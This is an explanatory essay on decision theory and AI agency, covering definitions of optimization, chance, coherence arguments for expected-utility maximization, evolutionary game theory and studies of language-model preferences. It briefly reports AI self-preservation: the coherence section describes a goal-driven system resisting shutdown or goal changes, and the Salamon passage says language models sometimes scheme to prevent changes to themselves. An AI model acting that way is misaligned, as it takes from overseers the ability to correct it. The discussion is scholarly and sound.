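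Herrmann's earlier paper with Garrabrant and Lopez-Wild, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), avoids the problem of finding acts in a physical history by taking free choice among acts as basic. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of act and state. In the paper's example, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, taking it is added to her set of acts. The theory can relate the old frame to the new one, or a sales department's options to those of its company. But it doesn't determine which physical systems have options, so anyone who wants to treat a rock as an agent has to specify the rock's acts.

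### Small by whose measure

Flint requires the target set to be small, but sets of configurations have no built-in size. Suppose an observer thinks the bedroom has no thermostat and gives a probability of 0.05 that its temperature will be in the target range at midnight. When she learns that it has one, she raises the probability to 0.98. If the size of a set is its probability, the target was small before she learned about the thermostat and is large afterward. A thermostat she knows to be more reliable would make the target even larger, so the bedroom would count less as an optimizing system.

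Eliezer Yudkowsky's older definition of optimization has a similar problem. He looks for results that rank high in an agent's preferences but would be unlikely to arise spontaneously, so we need to know how likely they would be without the agent. The four authors think the two definitions are roughly equivalent under certain assumptions, and that both depend on the probabilities someone assigns.

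#### Entropy

One reader proposed measuring optimization by entropy, or how uncertain an observer is about the final state. A stronger optimizer lets the observer predict that state more precisely, so she learns less by seeing it. Herrmann replied that this measure still depends on how we describe the possibilities.

The bedroom example shows this. If the observer distinguishes only "in range" from "out of range", learning about the thermostat reduces her entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.14. Suppose instead that she divides the possible temperatures into 20 bands, one of which is the target, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.05. If she later gives the target band 0.98 and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over the other 19, her entropy falls from 4.32 bits to 0.23. The reduction is about 28 times as large, even though the thermostat and the room are the same.

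Herrmann was thinking of continuous quantities, where the difficulty is worse. The most natural extension of entropy to them can be negative and changes with the choice of coordinates. Relative entropy avoids both problems by comparing the observer's probabilities with a reference distribution, but someone must choose the reference. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* involves a similar choice. It shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world in a particular code, and different codes correspond to different goals.

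#### A baseline without the agent

For the bedroom, an obvious reference is the probabilities without the thermostat. Relative entropy is then 4.1 bits whether we use two categories or 20. Another reader proposed a similar baseline, requiring that the target be unlikely if the agent is absent or acts at random, and likely if it is present and acts normally.

Herrmann answered that it can be hard to say what would happen without the agent. We can unplug a thermostat, but it is less clear what to remove from a city to get the same city without its government. This is easier if the observer is unsure whether there is an agent. Suppose she thinks the bedroom is equally likely to have a thermostat or not. Her probability for the target is then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.515, and her probability given that there is no thermostat is still 0.05.

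Herrmann was inclined to think this might be all we need, but not that it defines an optimizing system. Once the observer is certain that there is an optimizer, she no longer considers the target unlikely, so by the definition there is no optimizer. The later requirement of austerity makes this problem harder to avoid, because the possibility that there is no thermostat drops out of her model as soon as she is certain that there is one.

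MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the other baseline, an agent that acts at random. They measure how much better we predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some level of skill, than by assuming that all its options are equally likely. For example, a mouse with cheese on one side goes toward it 80% of the time. Its score is

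$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The mouse scores zero if its movements make no difference to whether it gets the cheese.

A rock also scores zero if sitting still is its only option. But if we list rolling away as a second option and choose a utility function that ranks sitting still higher, the rock scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, given the options we decide the system had. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes where we draw the boundary between it and its surroundings.

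### Chance as a pattern of belief

Herrmann and Lopez-Wild accept that optimization is relative to an observer, because they think probability and possibility always are. Only one trajectory will happen, and the others are in the model because someone considers them possible. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni explain why probabilities can be degrees of belief and still behave much like objective chances, so the observer can't just choose any numbers she likes.

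They find the usual accounts of objective chance unsatisfying. If a coin's chance of heads is how often it lands heads in the long run, it is unclear how long the run must be, or how the definition applies to an event that happens only once. If the chance is a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of the coin, it looks like a mysterious extra force, because the same toss repeated exactly would presumably land the same way.

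Their alternative relies on exchangeability. A person's beliefs about a series of tosses are exchangeable if the order makes no difference to her, so that she thinks "heads, tails, heads" exactly as likely as "tails, heads, heads". This is weaker than independence. If she thought the tosses were independent, a hundred heads in a row would not change what she expected next, but with exchangeable beliefs she can learn from them. De Finetti proved that if her beliefs about an endless series are exchangeable, they have the same form as beliefs about an unknown chance $\theta$. When her opinion about $\theta$ has a density $f$, the probability of any particular sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

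$$P=\int_0^1 \theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, which means that $f(\theta)=1$ and every value of $\theta$ is equally plausible. She then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. By the formula, the sequence she saw had a probability of 1/1320, and the same sequence followed by another head had a probability of 1/1980. Her probability that the next toss is heads is the second number divided by the first:

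$$\frac{1/1980}{1/1320}=\frac{8}{12}\approx 0.67$$

In general, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The last step of the calculation uses only her beliefs about sequences of tosses, although the calculation looks like learning about a hidden property of the coin. The observer's 0.05 for the bedroom could come from past nights in the same way, if she regards those nights as interchangeable. She probably wouldn't regard them that way if she knew which ones were in winter.

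A reader pointed out that the theorem fails for finite series. Suppose we draw both marbles from a bag with one red and one blue. The two possible orders are equally likely, so our beliefs are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws makes it certain that the colours will differ. Herrmann agreed and said the gap shrinks as the series gets longer, so the infinite case approximates a long finite one well.

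#### Propensities and quantum mechanics

Another reader objected that subjective probability ignores the facts that make some beliefs better than others. For example, someone could believe that a perfectly symmetrical coin has a 10% chance of landing heads. The reader compared denying propensities to denying that a vase is breakable because breakability would be a mysterious force. People also say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which seems contradictory if probability is only degree of belief.

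Herrmann didn't answer this objection, but de Finetti's theorem partly answers it. Suppose a person's prior favours low values of $\theta$, so that she starts at 10% and moves to $(h+1)/(n+10)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she puts the probability of another head at 0.496, while someone who started with the uniform prior puts it at 0.5. She can then say that her first estimate was too low, meaning that the evidence has corrected it. This answer doesn't cover events that happen only once. It also doesn't cover a person who is certain of 10% and treats the tosses as independent. Her beliefs are exchangeable and consistent, but she never learns from the tosses and will lose bets.

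The objection from quantum mechanics is more serious, since on some interpretations the result of a measurement really is a matter of chance. Two commenters on *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* complained that it dismisses this objection. One argued that probability could be in both the mind and the world, so evidence that it is in the mind does not count against its also being in the world. The other noted that removing chance from quantum theory tends to make it more complicated.

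Herrmann largely agreed. Some versions of quantum mechanics, such as Everett's many-worlds interpretation and Bohm's, are deterministic, but in others chance is fundamental, and we should not rule those out. De Finetti's theorem shows that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need objective chances, but it doesn't show that there are none. One reader pointed out that this is a more modest claim than the post's title.

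However, real physical chances would not settle how small the thermostat's target is. The chance that this bedroom is in range at midnight, with its thermostat working, would still be high. The low chance that makes the target small is for a bedroom without a thermostat, and someone has to decide what that bedroom would be like.

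## Whether capable systems become expected-utility maximizers

Even if it is hard to say how far any present system is an expected-utility maximizer, we can ask whether AI systems will become more like one as they improve. The usual reason for thinking so is the coherence argument. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a well-known version, which has two premises and a conclusion:

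1. Unless we can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one open to the agent does better in some respect it cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, or at least not in ways that people can notice.
3. So we will be able to describe such systems as maximizing expected utility.

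People worry about the conclusion because a system with a fixed utility function might single-mindedly maximize it. A system whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, and would prove fewer if someone switched it off or changed its goal. It would therefore have reasons to acquire resources and resist its developers, even though nobody gave it those aims. Being an expected-utility maximizer doesn't by itself imply this, since we can describe even a rock as maximizing some utility function. The danger comes from utility functions that depend mostly on the future state of the world.

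### The case for the first premise

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples in which someone whose choices fit no utility function wastes something she values. One is a money pump with pizza toppings, and another is about a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and save three lives each. He could have saved 30 lives with the same money. If no reallocation would save more lives, then, apart from complications with very large purchases, there is a price per life such that he buys everything that costs less per life and nothing that costs more. He then acts as if he had set that price, even if he never thought of one.

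A similar example is meant to show why probabilities should add up to 1. Someone believes a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads and a 0.7 probability of landing tails. She is offered a trade in which she gives up one apple and gets 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. By her calculation the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands.

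Yudkowsky turns a version of Allais's choices into a money pump against people who violate the independence axiom. A coin is about to be tossed, and heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million for certain if a switch is set to A, or gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. Before the toss, A therefore offers a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer B, so they would pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move it back.

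This shows less than the hospital example, because someone who foresaw that she would move the switch back could keep both pennies by leaving it alone. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that agents can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that nobody has proved it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker. Arguments about sure losses from bets, like the one with the apples, restrict an agent's probabilities but not her preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky acknowledges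 in a footnote that the essay's own examples are not proofs.

Thornley thinks completeness is the doubtful assumption. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and we can't represent her as maximizing expected utility.

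A money pump also works against preferential gaps. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The trader then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again. She ends up with only the egg, which is worse than what she started with.

But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can think ahead. But the rule makes her choices depend on her past. If she had found the album in an attic, she might well have swapped it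 for the egg.

The best reply in the comments was that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too demanding. The commenter proved a small theorem about an agent who has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If no series of switches can return her to her starting world with less money, her preferences contain no cycles. Suppose she would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, and would return to the first for nothing. She could then end up back where she began but poorer, which contradicts the assumption. The commenter said that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-English summary needn't list them all. Another reader made the same point by comparing Thornley's objection to denying that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting exists because it too has assumptions.

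Thornley accepted the small theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility requires more than that. Thornley and the commenter agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. They also agreed that coherence theorems can't establish the risk from AI by themselves, though the commenter thought there were other plausible reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. The argument still lacks a reason to expect complete preferences, and Thornley's rule shows that avoiding losses isn't one.

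Maximizing expected utility does not always rule out choosing a dominated act. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an act and one that is better in every state. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage allows each to have probability zero although together they have probability 1. Let one act be better than another by $1/n$ in state $n$. The first thousand states have a total probability of zero, so the better act's advantage in expected utility is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for the first $N$ states, for any finite $N$, so the advantage is zero. The problem disappears if we require the probabilities of infinitely many separate states to add up in the usual way, but then we can no longer give every set of states a probability, which Savage wanted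 to do.

### Other things a mind could become

In December 2024, Anna Salamon asked on LessWrong whether the VNM agent is one of several options for what minds can grow into. Salamon meant an agent whose utility function never changes, which is more than the axioms require. Language models sometimes act like this, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. Salamon wondered whether any sufficiently smart mind would become such an agent, or whether the models are imitating people's predictions about AI. There may be several simple mathematical descriptions of a mind, each of which becomes easier for a mind to fit the more it tries to.

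Salamon's tentative example of an alternative, taken from Garrabrant, is an economy. If a rich man fears floods, he spends money preparing whenever one is possible, which leaves him less influence over what the economy produces if no flood comes. What the economy does in dry weather therefore depends on whether there might have been a flood, which violates the independence axiom. Yet economies can last a long time and get better at producing things. Salamon admitted to having no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders, but also had none of how a VNM agent keeps its goals from changing.

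Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that what matters is how much an agent cares about the future. Someone who cares only about the distant future has good reason to avoid money pumps, but someone who also cares about how she acts can admit that her behaviour costs her money and still want to behave that way. Byrnes thought future AI systems might have both kinds of preference, but noted that an AI that cares only about the future will, other things being equal, have more effect on it.

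Herrmann suggested in the same discussion that one could look for alternatives either by keeping the framework of gambles and outcomes and looking for different patterns of preference, or by changing the framework. Herrmann's example of a different framework was Jeffrey–Bolker, in which agents don't have to rank situations they consider impossible and can think of their acts as part of the world.

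This gives Salamon a different picture of how an agent sees the world, but as Herrmann noted, the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem also represents rational preferences as expected-utility maximization. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent could want to prove theorems as single-mindedly as a VNM agent. Standard Jeffrey–Bolker theory also requires complete preferences, so Thornley's objection applies to it too. Showing that a kind of agent is mathematically consistent doesn't show that learning or competition would produce one.

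### Equilibrium play without reasoning

Herrmann and Mohseni helped write *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* (January 2025), a post about what learning and competition produce. It focuses on Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Highly rational players can reason their way to one if they share the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that they are all rational. Real players rarely meet these conditions. The "low road" is the route to equilibrium for players who only copy others, learn by trial and error, or reproduce.

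The post models this with the replicator dynamics. If $x_i$ is the share of a population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is the average payoff of that strategy and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of the whole population, then the share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become less common. The same equation describes the average behaviour of people who copy those doing better than they are, and of learners who repeat actions that paid off. A version with discrete time steps has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Each strategy corresponds to a hypothesis, with its old share as the prior probability and its payoff as the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

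In the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Each is either a hawk, which fights, or a dove, which doesn't. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two doves share the prize.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If a share $x$ of the population are hawks, a hawk gets $-x+2(1-x)=2-3x$ on average and a dove gets $1-x$. With 20% hawks, hawks get 1.4 and doves 0.8, so hawks spread. With 80% hawks, hawks get −0.4 and doves 0.2, so doves spread. The payoffs are equal when $2-3x=1-x$, which gives $x=1/2$. From any starting mixture of the two, the population moves toward half hawks and half doves, which is a Nash equilibrium.

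No animal needs to know the payoffs or think about what the others will do. The population doesn't maximize anything obvious either. Its average payoff is 0.5 at equilibrium, but would be 1 if every animal were a dove. Selection can't keep the population all doves, because a single hawk among them would get 2.

#### Where equilibrium gives the wrong prediction

Equilibrium play is not guaranteed either. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose B, and otherwise get nothing. If everyone chooses A, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a small group who choose B will sometimes meet each other and get 1, so B spreads and the population leaves the equilibrium. Requiring that anyone who switches does strictly worse would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude the stable mixture in the hawk–dove game, where hawks and doves do equally well.

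Biologists therefore use the evolutionarily stable strategy, which must be a best reply to itself. If a rival strategy does equally well against it, it must also do better against the rival than the rival does against itself. The half-and-half mixture passes this test. It gets −0.5 against hawks, who get −1 against each other, and 1.5 against doves, who get 1 against each other.

But the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy also misses some outcomes. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange by sneaking past them to mate, so the shares of each type keep cycling. In other games, a population settles at a point that isn't an evolutionarily stable strategy. In *The Limitations of Equilibrium Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Mohseni (2019) shows that, even with the replicator dynamics and a standard definition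 of stability, every equilibrium concept he examines predicts outcomes that evolution wouldn't produce, misses ones that it would, or, in most cases, does both.

When there are several stable equilibria, the one a population reaches can depend on where it starts. If drivers copy those who are successful, they will all end up driving on whichever side most of them started on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, researchers initially hoped that the theory would help explain which equilibrium players reach.

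#### What follows for trained systems

These results suggest that training could produce an AI system that plays a game well without calculating expected utilities or having beliefs about its opponents. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons like the agents of decision theory. The replicator dynamics give some support to the coherence argument's second premise, because they eliminate any strategy that does strictly worse than another against every opponent, as long as all strategies are present at the start. But "worse" here refers to the payoffs that drive selection, and a system that training selects for earning high rewards need not value rewards, just as a hawk need not value having more offspring.

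Modern training also usually adjusts one large network, not the shares of a few fixed strategies, so we can't assume it follows the same equation. And the results don't show what a system that reasons well would do. A reader asked whether the results were relevant to rationality itself, and the reply conceded that failures by limited players are no argument against equilibrium play by highly rational ones. It cited one result that rational players who learn from repeated games will reach an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and another that in some games of nearly pure conflict they can't learn to predict each other.

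### Preferences in language models

Mohseni asks which theory of rational action AI systems will converge on and which they should converge on. These two puzzles arise only if the systems become more coherent than Mohseni thought they were in 2025. Mohseni told Carnegie Mellon University that solving the puzzles might help people forecast and guide AI systems that surpass humans in many areas.

Some measurements suggest that language models are already fairly coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They asked each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that the probability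 of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, while a model choosing at random would produce cycles in 25%. This is good evidence of transitivity but weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". Thornley's example of the egg and album shows that someone can choose between two things without having a complete preference. To find a gap in a model's preferences, we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed.

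Later work confirms that cycles are rare but finds other departures from the theory. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option doesn't change how someone chooses between the first two.

Noise around a single ranking may not explain the remaining inconsistencies. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If all its utilities are equally noisy, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that one model, gpt-oss-20b, broke this rule more than noise would explain when deciding whom a self-driving car should spare. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model, which lets some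 utilities be noisier than others and so allows such violations.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) finds less support for the idea of several rankings. It tested models on 12 sets of moral choices, and no model's choices were transitive in all 12. But a single ranking fitted the choices better than random sampling from several rankings, which didn't fit any model in most of the sets. The two papers use different tests, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave the source of the inconsistencies unclear.

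Even consistent preferences may change with the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the context in which models were supposedly deployed. The models' ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. A change of utility scale can't explain this, because if one improvement is worth twice as much as another on one scale, it is worth twice as much on all of them. So at least in these choices, the models don't have one fixed utility function.

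A model's rankings of outcomes don't show that it evaluates gambles by expected utility, which requires its preferences to satisfy the independence axiom. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes tests of all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but in the tests of independence and continuity, the model is told to maximize money. Those two tests therefore don't show whether the model is an expected-utility maximizer, only whether it can reason as one when asked.

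#### Choices and behaviour

If these preferences are goals, they should also affect what the models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and could predict 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome the model ranked high and the other for an outcome it ranked low.

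Judges who didn't know which text was which preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance, but when a text was written under an instruction to try hard, they preferred it 76.8% of the time. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real, but the promise had some effect, since they wrote worse texts when the outcome was harmful. Evidently, a utility function that predicts a model's questionnaire answers can still predict its effort poorly.

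Expected utility also requires beliefs, and the studies of preference mostly leave these aside. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that something inside a language model represents its beliefs:

- **Accuracy.** It should mostly match the truth on subjects the model has learned about.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logical relations. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.
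- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its answers.

We could apply similar standards to preferences. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted are fairly coherent, but they seem to fail a standard of use, at least for writing and translation.

Tests like these can't show which theory of rational action AI systems will converge on, since evidential and causal agents could both pass them. Coherence also doesn't determine what a system should want. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes scoring models by how far their behaviour is from anything a rational agent could do, and using the score as a penalty in training. This could make models more coherent whether or not the risk of being money-pumped would, but the penalty is zero for any consistent objective, including a harmful one.
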